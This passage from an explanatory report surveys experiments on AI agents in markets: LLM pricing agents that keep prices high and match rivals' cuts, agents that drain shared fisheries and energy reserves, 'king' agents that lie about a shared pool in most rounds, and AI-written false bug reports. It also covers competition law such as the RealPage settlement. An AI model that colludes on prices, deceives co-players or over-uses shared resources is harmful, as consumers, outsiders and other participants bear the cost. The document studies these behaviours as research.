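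To check that the test also detects punishment when it occurs, Tran and Yu instructed Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with one period at the competitive price. When they forced one agent to cut its price by 0.26, the other lowered its price by 0.45, or 1.72 times the initial cut, and the agent that cut first lost money. Q-learning programs responded with cuts 1.3 times the initial one without being told to punish, and the initial cut also lost money.

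Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin reported in 2024 that Q-learning programs also start price wars after a rival raises its price. Tran and Yu found the same, with one program cutting its price by 1.26 times the amount of its rival's 10% rise. A cartel has no reason to punish a member for charging more, so the programs seem to react to any departure from their usual prices. The reaction still deters price cuts, and Tran and Yu count it as enforcement regardless of its cause.

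### What training teaches

Tran and Yu then trained small language models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, with reinforcement learning. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B typically charged more than 8 for a product that cost 1, earned about an eighth of the competitive profit, and did not respond to its rival. They trained the model against different rivals and then paired each trained model with a copy of itself.

| Rival during training | Usual price against its own copy | Response to a 10% cut | Did the cut pay? |
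|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | None | No, because the price was already near the competitive level |
| A program that copied its last price | 2.00 | None | Yes, in all three runs |
| A program that often cheated | 2.00 in seven of nine runs | A full match | No in four of the nine runs |

In self-play, the model learned to add 0.50 to its cost, close to the competitive markup of 0.47, and did so for all but two of 8,000 prices. After the currency changed, it still added 0.50 and earned only about a ninth of the competitive profit. Neither copy of the model systematically undercut the other during training, so training gave the model no incentive to track its rival's price.

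The copying program charged whatever the model had charged one period earlier. A price cut won customers for only one period before the program matched it, so the model learned to charge about the monopoly price. Two copies of the trained model each charged 2.00 and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. But when Tran and Yu forced one copy to cut its price, the other did not respond. The model had not learned to punish price cuts, because its training rival never cut its price first. A merchant who undercut this model would have made more money.

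The cheating program usually charged the monopoly price, but from the third period it cut it by 10% to 25% about half the time. The model trained against this program learned to copy the cuts. In seven of nine runs, two copies of this model also settled at 2.00, with almost the same profits as the pairs trained against the copying program. A competition authority that looked only at prices and profits could not have distinguished the two kinds of pair. When Tran and Yu put one model of each kind in the same market, both charged 2.00, and forced cuts showed which of them would respond.

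Enforcement by copying was weak. At 2.00, a 10% cut gains about 0.088, and a copied cut costs the first seller about 0.097 a period later. If the two sellers keep passing the low price back and forth, the first seller's total is:

0.088 − 0.097δ + 0.088δ² − 0.097δ³ + …

Here δ is the value of next period's profit relative to today's. The cut loses money in the long run only if δ is above about 0.91. Tran and Yu use 0.95 but count only nine periods, so their sum starts and ends with a gain. The cut makes about 0.04 over nine periods and loses about 0.02 over ten. Many pairs didn't follow this exact pattern, but the count of four runs in nine depends partly on how many periods Tran and Yu included, and two of the four were close calls.

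A 20% cut lost money in all seven runs with high prices. Cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the other agent copied them, because a price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price and both sellers earn more by lowering their prices slightly. In the other two runs, the agents often drove each other's prices down to cost or below.

A company could create this kind of enforcement by accident. Training rewarded the model only for making money against a rival that cheated, not for keeping a cartel together. If competing shops then used the same model, it could keep their prices high.

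### The price war that models rarely tried

The model could have done better against the cheating program by starting a price war. If the model answered a cheat with a price at least 0.10 below both the program's price and the competitive price, the program stopped cheating for ten periods. Each price war cost the model about 27% of one period's competitive profit. Over a 16-period practice market, a model that held the monopoly price and answered every cheat with a price war would have earned about 5% more than one that copied the cuts.

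No language model learned unaided to answer a rival's price cut with a price war. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions that a model tries, and in each run Qwen3-0.6B tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 replies to a price cut. Copying the rival's last price was easier because that price was in the prompt. Larger models might do better after training, but untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters tried a price war no more often.

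Q-learning programs, which try every price, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed 30 times as much experience as the language models had. With a similar amount of experience, they found it in only one of 50 runs.

Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's replies to a rival's price cut with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen the war itself. By the end of training, it chose a price war in 30% to 58% of its own replies, depending on the run. However, it often learned to start price wars only in particular circumstances. The training markets lasted 16 periods, and the prompt included the period number. In one run, the trained model started a price war over a 20% cut in period 3 but only matched the same cut in period 51. A regulator who tested this model only in long-running markets would have missed its price wars.

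The learned prices were also easy to change. When Tran and Yu added "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt, 12 of 19 trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B charged 1.34 instead of their usual price in at least 90% of periods. That is below the competitive price, so customers would benefit. But one of these models charged about 1.70 when given that as its reference price, so a badly chosen number could also keep prices high.

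### Agents that received only instructions

Tran and Yu tested nine models in the pricing market without any extra training, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. The others could easily be mistaken for a cartel. Qwen3-32B, for example, charged almost exactly the monopoly price on average, earned profits 39% above the competitive level, and responded to a rival's large price cut by lowering its own price more than a seller maximising today's profit would. But a version that ignored the future charged nearly as much and reacted in nearly the same way. After the change of currency, Qwen3-32B's average price fell to a quarter of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The model seems to have relied on habits about numbers and prices that happened to produce a high price in the original currency.

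In contrast, GPT-5.2 matched a 10% price cut in full when Tran and Yu gave it the prompt that had led to the highest prices in the experiments by Fish's group and let it reason at length. Many of its written plans included a rule to match a rival's cut without going lower. A version that ignored the future matched less than half of the 10% cut.

Even so, GPT-5.2 agents reached stable, cartel-like prices in only two of eight markets, at about 1.81 and 1.87. In a third market, prices settled at about 2.56, far above the monopoly price, and the agents earned 39% less than competitive sellers would. Two markets had low prices, one had two very different prices, and the remaining two had prices that were still falling when the experiment ended. Profits averaged 14% above the competitive level, but this difference could be due to chance.

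To test whether matching was only another habit, Tran and Yu returned to the market at 1.81 and changed one sentence to make the agent's goal the current period's profit. The notes still contained the plan to match cuts, but the agent followed only about 40% of a cut, as a short-sighted seller would. The original agent therefore seems to have matched cuts for the sake of future profits. This is the best evidence so far of an LLM agent deliberately enforcing a high price, although it comes from four forced cuts in one market, which the researchers picked because its prices looked like a cartel's.

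Losing money on a price cut is weak evidence of punishment. The forced cuts lost about as much against the version that ignored the future, partly because the agent that made the cut also changed its own later prices. Tran and Yu therefore judge GPT-5.2 by the size of the response to the cut.

The agents' writing was a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and the open models did so in up to 16% of theirs, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. Searching the agents' notes for threats would therefore have flagged several models that never retaliated.

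Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so their results don't settle the original claim about that model. Like Fish and colleagues, they found that GPT-5.2 responds to price cuts, but they found high prices much less consistently. Their markets lasted 100 periods instead of 300, which may explain some of the difference. A test that cuts the price for only one period could also miss a seller that tolerates one cut and punishes only repeated ones. Nobody has yet run this test on the Claude and Gemini agents that kept prices high in Lee's four-seller markets.

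### Traders who hold back

Financial traders in a cartel earn more by trading less. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth more than its current price. Each wants to buy, but large orders push the price up and reduce the profit on every share. In the market that Tran and Yu simulated, two cooperating traders would each place orders about a quarter smaller than competing traders would, and earn an eighth more.

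Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji reported in 2025 that Q-learning traders can earn more than the competitive profit in such a market. According to Tran and Yu, the study gives two explanations. The programs punish a rival that trades too aggressively when there is little random trading by others, but when there is a lot, a flaw in how the programs learn makes them trade cautiously. Random trades sometimes make a large order turn out badly by chance, and a program that then gives the order a low score may never try it again.

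Tran and Yu's simulations support the second explanation. The programs' orders were 86% of the way from the competitive size to the cartel size, but when the researchers made one program trade more aggressively, the other didn't react and the change was profitable. Programs that ignored the future traded even less, although the threat of punishment could not have restrained them. A program that ignored the future and had no rival also traded about a third less than it should have. When Tran and Yu changed the learning rule so that programs also learned from orders they had not placed, the apparent cartel disappeared.

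With little random trading, the programs responded to an aggressive rival, which fits the first explanation. The response was slightly too weak to make aggression unprofitable, and the aggressive program gained only about 1% of a period's competitive profit. The two studies' results therefore differ mainly in how strong the punishment is in markets with little random trading.

Language models didn't punish rivals in this market unless instructed to. In 140 tests, Tran and Yu found two statistically significant responses, about as many as chance would produce. Most of these agents earned no more than competing traders would, so they had no cartel to defend. But the 35 tests on agents that earned at least the competitive profit found no significant response either. When two Qwen3-8B agents could message each other, roughly 80% of the messages proposed acting together, and none contained a threat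 to the other trader. Neither agent reacted when the researchers forced its partner to trade more aggressively.

### How human cartels punish

In the simplest economic theory of cartels, members respond to any cheating by returning to competitive prices, perhaps for good. Some real cartels have come close to this. In the 1880s, American railways agreed on rates for carrying grain from Chicago to the East Coast, and the agreement repeatedly broke down into price wars.

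Edward Green and Robert Porter explained in 1984 how a price war can start when nobody has cheated. A firm that can't see its rivals' prices can't tell whether its sales fell because a rival secretly cut its price or because customers are buying less. The agents in the pricing experiments didn't have this problem because they saw every price. Tran and Yu's traders did have it when they could see only the total of all orders. Agents told to punish aggressive trading then often reacted to random orders from other people and did not respond clearly to real cheating.

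Other cartels have punished more gently. In *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied notes from the meetings of American sugar refiners in the 1920s and 1930s. Some refiners cheated, but the others retaliated only to a limited extent, and they used the meetings to establish whether anyone had cheated. In the lysine cartel, a producer that sold more than its share was supposed to buy from those that had sold less, to compensate them without a price war.

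GPT-5.2 behaved more like the sugar refiners than the railways. It matched a price cut without going lower, and in the market at 1.81 both agents returned to their old price one period later in five of six tests. Tran and Yu compare its rule to a shop's promise to match any lower price. Such a promise can discourage rivals from cutting prices because they know a cut will win them few customers.

Nobody has run the same test on people. Researchers can't copy a person's memory and replay the market with one price changed, so they would have to compare many groups, some with a forced price cut and some without. The comparison would show how strongly people usually respond, and whether GPT-5.2 is unusual in fully matching the cut.

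Tran and Yu's pricing markets also had only two sellers, which makes punishment simple. In a market with five sellers, a seller that lowers its price to punish a cheat also takes customers from the three that kept to the high price, and they may mistake the punishment for more cheating. Human cartels can meet to clear up the misunderstanding or penalize only the cheat, but an agent that can respond only by changing its price can't target the cheat alone.

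## Costs that fall on third parties

Pollution and overfishing harm people who took no part in the sale, whereas a cartel overcharges its own customers, who can at least refuse to buy. In experiments, LLM agents often exhaust a resource they share, although newer models do better than those of 2024 when the resource is plentiful. Nearly all of these experiments are abstract games in which agents harm themselves or each other. There is very little evidence on firms that profit by harming outsiders.

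### Why everyone takes too much

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, used a game in which ten players share a pool of 100 tokens. Each player takes between 0 and 10. The experimenters triple whatever remains and divide it equally:

payoff = tokens taken + 3 × (100 − total taken by everyone) ÷ 10

A player who takes one more token gains 1 and loses 0.3 from the shared remainder, a net gain of 0.7. The other nine players lose 0.3 each, or 2.7 in total, so the group ends up 2 worse off.

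| Nine players each take | The tenth takes | The tenth ends with | The others each end with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 0 | 10 | 37 | 27 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The tenth player gains 7 by taking 10 tokens instead of none, whatever the others do. If everyone takes 10, each ends with 10 instead of 30.

Kumar and colleagues tested 41 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and only 0.5% of the results came near the best outcome for the group. The other groups didn't necessarily empty the pool. If every player takes 5 tokens, for example, each ends with 20, halfway between the two extremes. Larger models did slightly better. Across the study's six games, a model ten times as large was closer to the group's best outcome by about 6% of the gap between that outcome and the selfish one.

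Taking all 10 tokens is rational for an agent whose goal is to maximise its own payoff. The agent is free-riding, which means it benefits from others' restraint without showing any itself. Agents can also overuse a resource because they fail to foresee the damage to themselves, and that problem needs a different remedy.

### Emptying a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the agents together catch 50 tons a month, the lake always refills and each agent gets 120 tons in a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons in total.

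Suppose four agents catch 10 tons each and the fifth takes the remaining 60. It gets 60 tons once instead of 120 over the year. Even a selfish agent should therefore hold back unless it expects the others to empty the lake first, so emptying the lake is usually a failure of foresight. Taking slightly too much, however, can be profitable free-riding. If the fifth agent catches 12 tons, the lake holds 96 the next month, and all five can restore it by catching 9.2 tons each instead of 10. The fifth agent is then 1.2 tons ahead and the others are each 0.8 behind.

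In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested whether AI agents could sustain a shared lake, a shared pasture, and a river polluted by the agents' own factories, with a total of 15 runs per model. The agents mostly emptied the lake. Of the 13 models in the main results, eight never kept a shared resource going for 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in eight of its 15 runs. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%. When a selfish newcomer joined four established GPT-4o agents, the group's success rate fell from 53% to 33%, a difference of only three runs.

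Piatti and colleagues attribute the agents' overuse of the resource to poor foresight. Their best evidence is a prompt that made the agents preserve the resource for significantly longer. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the prompt told agents that stocks would fall next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. This fits their explanation, since the agents no longer had to calculate that amount themselves. But the prompt also gave them a suitable number to copy, and the pricing models that Tran and Yu trained often copied a number from the prompt without any reason to, so the agents may have caught the right amount without understanding why it was right.

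### Whether newer models do better

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) repeated the fishing experiment with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round and starved if it ran short and had no savings. The fishery lasted all 12 rounds in 29 of 40 runs (72.5%), compared with an average of about 13% for the 13 models from 2024. Nobody starved in 21 of those 29 runs.

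Part of this improvement comes from the choice of game. Rehm used only the lake, where the older models also did better than in the pasture or the river. In Borah (2026), *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, GPT-4o itself preserved a shared pool of money in all five runs. Borah's agents received part of their pay from what remained in the pool each round, which gave them an immediate reason to leave money in it. The rules of the game can therefore matter as much as the age of the model.

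The newer models still did badly when fish were scarce. Rehm let the lake's capacity shrink to 65. This was a harsh test, because it left just enough fish for all five agents if they saved from the good years and wasted almost nothing. The fishery lasted in only 20% of runs, and in 5% it lasted without anyone starving.

### Running down a shared battery

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, set an easier test of scarcity, and agents failed that too. Four copies of a model each manage one household's electricity. A household needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night and has 7.25 to spare from the day, so the four need another 11 kWh from a shared reserve. The reserve holds 60 kWh, starts at 30, and refills like a fish stock:

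refill = r × reserve × (1 − reserve ÷ 60)

In the scarcest of the main settings, r is 0.611. The reserve refills by 9.2 kWh when it holds 30 kWh but by only 5.1 kWh when it holds 10, so households that together take 11 kWh every night drain it slowly at first and then faster. At the start, they could have stopped the decline if each had used 0.46 kWh less a night, under 5% of its needs.

The agents' goal was to keep their own electricity running. They knew that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone, but they couldn't talk to each other. The table shows how far the reserve fell below the level at which it refills fastest, averaged over 24 rounds.

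| Demand as a share of the fastest refill | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 110% | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 120% | 39% | 46% | 58% |

At the highest demand, 29 of the 30 runs emptied the reserve. Selfishness alone doesn't explain this result, because what a purely selfish household would do depends on how much it values future electricity. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that such a household would keep the reserve healthy if it valued electricity in the next round at 95% of electricity now, but would drain it about as far as Grok did if it valued the next round at only 90%.

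The agents behaved as if they were impatient, which may have been reasonable, since nobody told them how long a run would last. An agent that sees a 10% chance of the run ending each round should value the next round at about 90% of this one. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish poor planning from a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate. Longer reasoning helped only Gemini, whose shortfall dropped from 46% to 10%, while GPT's and Grok's shortfalls did not improve.

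### One powerful member

Sharing also breaks down when one agent has more power than the rest. Borah's game has four agents and a pool of $120. After each round, the money left in the pool doubles, up to $120. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains. In the equal version, all four choose at once and can take up to $30 each. In another version, a "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In a third, a "king" chooses last and can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it.

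The table gives the share of runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds, for six of the eleven models. Each figure comes from only five runs.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

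Kings that could lie did so in 94% of rounds, usually by understating the pool so that the others would take less.

As king, GPT-4o-mini did not apply what it could correctly answer about the game. In a separate test, it picked a sustainable amount every time, and all six models usually recognised that restraint pays more over several rounds, so ignorance doesn't explain the collapses. Clever selfishness doesn't explain them either, because greed earned less. A GPT-4o-mini king took about $73 in the first round, which earned it around $25 before the pool collapsed, while the average member of the groups with a GPT-4o king earned almost $240 over the 12 rounds.

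Human kings are greedy too, though less so than most of these models. Borah based the game on a 2011 experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in which 19 human kings took $18.16 on average. In the first round, GPT-4o kings took $17.40, GPT-5 kings $25.80 and Llama kings $60. The agents had a stronger reason to hold back, because they had future rounds to protect and the people played only once. However, Borah reports that the human subordinates left only $13.41 for the king. Kings cannot take more than is left, so at least one of the human figures must be mislabelled.

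### Why large groups do worse

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate free-riding. They instructed Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for sharing a resource such as a forest, some selfish and some for the common good. The models then turned the strategies into code, so running groups of up to 256 players took little compute.

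In each round, a greedy player harvests twice as much of the forest as a restrained one. In a group of four, one greedy player removes an extra eighth of the forest and bears much of the later loss. In a group of 64, the extra harvest is less than 1% of the forest. The greedy player still doubles its harvest but bears very little of the later loss.

Willis and colleagues next simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, and tended to copy users with higher earnings. This applies the selection by growth described earlier to the instructions people give their agents. After 2,000 generations in groups of four, 56% of users had cooperative agents and the groups achieved 91% of the best possible result. In groups of 64, only 19% had cooperative agents, and the groups achieved 15%.

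Small groups protect cooperation partly by chance. If half of all users are cooperative, one in 16 groups of four will have only cooperative members. Such a group does well, and other users copy its members. A group of 64 would almost never be entirely cooperative. Groups made up only of Claude's or GPT's cooperative strategies did well at every size, so size alone didn't prevent good results. Gemini's cooperative strategies achieved only about half of the best possible result in groups of 64.

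The selfishness in this experiment came from the users' instructions, so the results don't show how selfish the models are without them. They suggest that a population of users could move towards selfish agents even if most began with cooperative ones. Real users may not know how much their neighbours' agents earn, which would slow this shift.

### A tax on taking too much

The economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to others. In the earlier factory example, a tax of $5 on each item would turn the $3 that the factory and its customer gain into a loss of $2, so they would stop. Unlike the bargaining that Coase described, a tax doesn't require the fishermen to negotiate with anyone.

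*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) tests such a tax in a simulation of the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Nine households farm along the river and fish in the lake at its end. Each year they decide how many fields to irrigate. Those upstream take water first, so their choices can ruin crops downstream and kill the fish. The downstream households are closer to outsiders than the players harmed in the other games, because they cannot do the same in return.

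The tax applies to pairs of neighbours:

tax = 0.25 × (own fields + neighbour's fields) × own fields

If two neighbours irrigate four fields each, each pays 8 in tax. If one adds a fifth field, their tax rises by 3.25 to 11.25.

In some of Shi and colleagues' runs, language models played the farmers. In others, a conventional program calculated choices for two neighbours such that neither would gain by changing only its own choice. The table shows household wealth after 100 years and how much of the activity combined farming with fishing.

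| Who chose | Poorest household | Richest household | Farming and fishing combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, no tax | −246 | 3,310 | 6% |
| Program, with tax | 4,042 | 4,620 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1, told to be selfish | −7,133 | 2,850 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, told to be altruistic | −1,204 | 1,638 | 6% |

The poorest household with the tax ended up richer than the richest household without it. Upstream farmers gained too, apparently because the river and lake stayed healthy. But the wealth figures seem to include only income from farming and fishing, so they may leave out the tax the households paid. The tax also charges neighbours by the same formula, although an upstream household can harm more people than a downstream one.

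No language model faced the tax, so the result shows how perfectly calculating farmers would respond. LLM agents may respond differently, since those in the energy experiment failed to look after even their own supply. Telling the models to be altruistic usually left the poorest household with less debt but never sustained the mixed economy. A tax might work better on LLM agents than an appeal to altruism, but these runs didn't test this. A tax on profit would also give an agent no reason to change if its operator rewards it only for sales.

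### Talk and fines among people

People also overuse shared resources when they can't communicate. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner gave groups of eight people tokens to divide between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less as more people used it. Without communication, groups with plenty of tokens achieved about a fifth of the possible gain. Groups that could talk between rounds achieved nearly three-quarters, although nothing forced them to keep their promises. Groups that could fine each other but not talk did worse than groups that could do neither, after subtracting what they spent on fining each other. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines achieved about 90%.

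Talking also helped Piatti's agents, but the evidence on fines is less encouraging. In one version of the token game, Kumar and colleagues let agents spend one token to take two from a member of their own group of five. With fines, the models ended up slightly further from the group's best outcome than without them. They had good reason to use the fines, because if four agents each spend a token on fining the fifth, it loses 8, more than the 7 it gains by taking 10 tokens. If the fifth agent then stops, each of the other four gains 3 a round.

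Rehm's agents could write their own laws and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the fishery lasted and nobody starved in 30 of 40 runs with lawmaking, compared with 21 of 40 without it, but this difference could be due to chance after correction for the number of tests. When the lake could feed only four of the five agents, laws hardly helped. Agents proposed expelling a member but usually voted against it. Rehm then had agents vote repeatedly on one expulsion law. It passed 8% of the time when they saw who would have to leave, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come later and they saw no name.

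Groups with savings rarely had to make that choice. When Rehm gave some groups 100 units to share out, the number of runs without starvation rose from one in 40 to eleven. Ten of those eleven groups kept all five members.

Some human communities have managed shared land for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to graze more cows on the common pasture than he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this by counting cows. The villagers also knew each other and expected to stay, unlike the anonymous users in the simulation by Willis's group.

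### Harm to outsiders

The fishing and energy agents all suffered from their own overuse. A firm that pollutes someone else's river may never suffer at all, so foresight gives it no reason to stop. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested how people behave in that position. They offered individuals €10 to let a healthy laboratory mouse die, and 46% accepted. When a seller and a buyer bargained over money they could share only if the mouse died, 72% of sellers agreed to a price of €10 or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, 76% did.

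Many people in markets pay to avoid harming others. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao let people trade either a cheap product that harmed a third person or a more expensive one that didn't. Many Swiss participants kept choosing the harmless product, and Chinese participants did so less often. Trading may still weaken people's scruples, because someone else shares the blame or because sellers expect another seller to make the sale if they refuse.

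None of the commons experiments with LLM agents answers the same question, which would require comparing an agent that decides alone with one that trades, and having the harm fall on somebody outside the game. The agents also weren't running firms. Kumar's agents played for tokens, Rehm's for survival, and those in the energy experiment for a reliable supply. Piatti's river game did have factory owners, but they were polluting their own water. El and Zou's models competed for votes and likes. Disinformation can harm people who never read it, but the experiment counted false posts without measuring the harm.

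### Flooding people with requests

Attention is a shared resource too. If a message takes almost no effort to send but an hour to read, the sender can impose a far greater burden than he bears. People did this long before language models. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Chris Kanich and colleagues took over part of a criminal spam network and found that about 350 million emails produced 28 sales.

AI companies competing for growth have harmed third parties such as small websites. Willis and colleagues mention programs that overwhelmed code-hosting sites while collecting text to train language models. Drew DeVault, who runs the code-hosting site SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that he was spending between 20% and 100% of his working week on keeping these programs out. However, these programs are mostly conventional software that follows instructions and doesn't need a language model to decide what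 to do.

Volunteers who maintain free software face a similar problem. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were false ones written by AI, and that only about 5% of all reports described a real flaw. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. But researchers who checked their results carefully have used AI to find dozens of real bugs in curl.

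In October 2025 the main preprint server for computer science stopped accepting survey articles and opinion papers that hadn't already passed peer review, because language models had made them so easy to write. In these cases, people seem to have sent most of the reports and papers themselves, with a chatbot's help. Agents that act on their own could send many more.

A small deposit could discourage careless senders without shutting out careful ones. Suppose a report costs $0.10 to generate and has a 1% chance of earning a $500 reward. The sender gains $4.90 on average, while the maintainer loses an hour. If the project also requires a $10 deposit and returns it only for genuine reports, the sender loses $5 on average. A careful researcher who is right half the time loses an average of $5 per report in deposits but earns $250 in rewards. Ending the rewards also removes the financial reason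 to send careless reports, but then the careful researcher earns nothing.

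## Competition law and market rules for agents

In most countries, a firm can legally charge a high price but can't legally agree on one with a rival. So two pricing agents that reach the monopoly price independently may not be breaking any law. The law deals more easily with deceptive agents, because the business that uses an agent is generally responsible for what the agent tells customers. Researchers have proposed rules that don't depend on finding an agreement. In one experiment, fines for dividing up a market worked far better than a written ban.

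### Why cartel law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. Telling a rival about next month's prices can be a concerted practice even if neither firm promises anything. But under both laws a firm may watch its rivals' public prices and respond to them on its own.

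Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each owner can see the other's prices and knows the other would match a price cut within the hour. If both keep prices high for that reason, drivers pay as much as if the owners had met and agreed on prices, but only the agreement would be illegal.

The law professor Donald Turner defended this distinction in 1962. He argued that a firm with few rivals has to consider how they will react, and that a court that ordered it not to would end up setting the price itself. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that firms choose to keep prices high and that penalties could discourage them. As a judge in 2015, however, Posner ruled for four mobile phone companies whose customers had accused them of fixing the price of text messages. He wrote that tacit collusion was not illegal and that the evidence did not prove an agreement.

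Turner's objection is weaker against software, because a court could order a merchant to hide rivals' past prices from its agent but can't make a manager forget them. Hiding past prices from agents lowered the prices they set in the experiments by Bichler's group. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed a legal ban on pricing programs with certain properties, such as punishing a rival's price cut, since an authority can test a program for them.

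### Rivals that use the same program

Rivals can form an illegal agreement through a program they share, even if they never speak to each other. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the government's case against RealPage, which alleged that competing landlords agreed to give the company confidential data about their leases and to use recommendations based on one another's data. The government also alleged that they agreed to use software they knew would align their rents. For example, the software would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' rents, but it could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling.

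The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025, and a federal judge had approved it by 19 May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). RealPage's software must now base its rent recommendations on the landlord's own data and public information, with a few narrow exceptions, such as for properties with too little history. RealPage may still train its models on competitors' confidential data if the data are at least a year old and don't come from current leases. If the software can exceed its price ceiling by 5%, it must also be able to go 5% below its floor. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can inspect the code. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

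RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and North Carolina was still pursuing its own case after the approval, as WSOC-TV reported. The settlement gives tenants no money, but they can still sue for three times their losses. Two large landlords, Greystar and LivCor, have each paid $7 million to settle with groups of states, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

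The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (6 July 2026) applies the same reasoning to Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 homes. The government alleged that landlords who use the software understand it is likely to align their prices. The proposed terms are stricter than RealPage's, because Willow Bridge's own pricing software can't learn from other landlords' confidential data, however old.

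None of this would stop most of the LLM agents in the pricing experiments, which saw only their own results and prices, and any shopper can see a shop's prices. The settlement binds only RealPage and makes nothing legal for anyone else, so a critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* goes too far in saying that it "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". But a merchant could follow all of its data rules and still charge close to the monopoly price.

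Merchants who rent the same language model don't necessarily share any confidential data. In August 2025 a US appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. The guests who sued had by then dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other. A developer could therefore sell every shop a model that matches price cuts, like the one Tran and Yu trained, perhaps without anyone breaking the Sherman Act. The government would have a better case if the developer advertised the model as a way to keep everyone's prices up, because the merchants would then know they were joining a plan to do so.

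EU courts can infer agreement from silence. An online booking system in Lithuania sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting.

Some US states have passed laws specifically for shared pricing programs. Since January 2026, California has banned using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and has banned coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends. The definition covers any shared method that uses competitors' data, whether or not the data are confidential. The law also makes it easier to start a case, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that rule out independent decisions. New York's law, in force since December 2025, bans landlords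 from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that combines data from several landlords. Neither law clearly covers two merchants whose separate agents watch each other's prices.

### Rivals with separate agents

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warned in *AI and collusion* (4 March 2026) that agents told to maximise profit may learn to coordinate even if nobody intends it. UK cartel law, like EU law, applies only if there is an agreement or a concerted practice. However, the CMA can also open a market investigation, which lets it correct coordination without proving how the firms reached an understanding.

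The CMA's predecessor used this power against cement producers in 2014. It ordered one of them to sell a plant and delayed the publication of sales data that had helped producers monitor each other. A similar order could limit an agent's access to its rivals' price history. US authorities have no closely equivalent power.

A broader ban would create problems. If the law prohibited high prices by themselves, it would penalize the GPT-5 nano agents in Lee's markets, which charged more than a cartel would and earned less than they would have under competition. If it prohibited agents from responding to rivals' prices, a merchant's agent couldn't match a discount. The CMA also credits pricing software with lowering firms' costs and helping prices adjust to shortages. A narrower rule against punishing price cuts would avoid some of these problems, but an agent that matches every cut may look helpful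 to the customer who gets the lower price.

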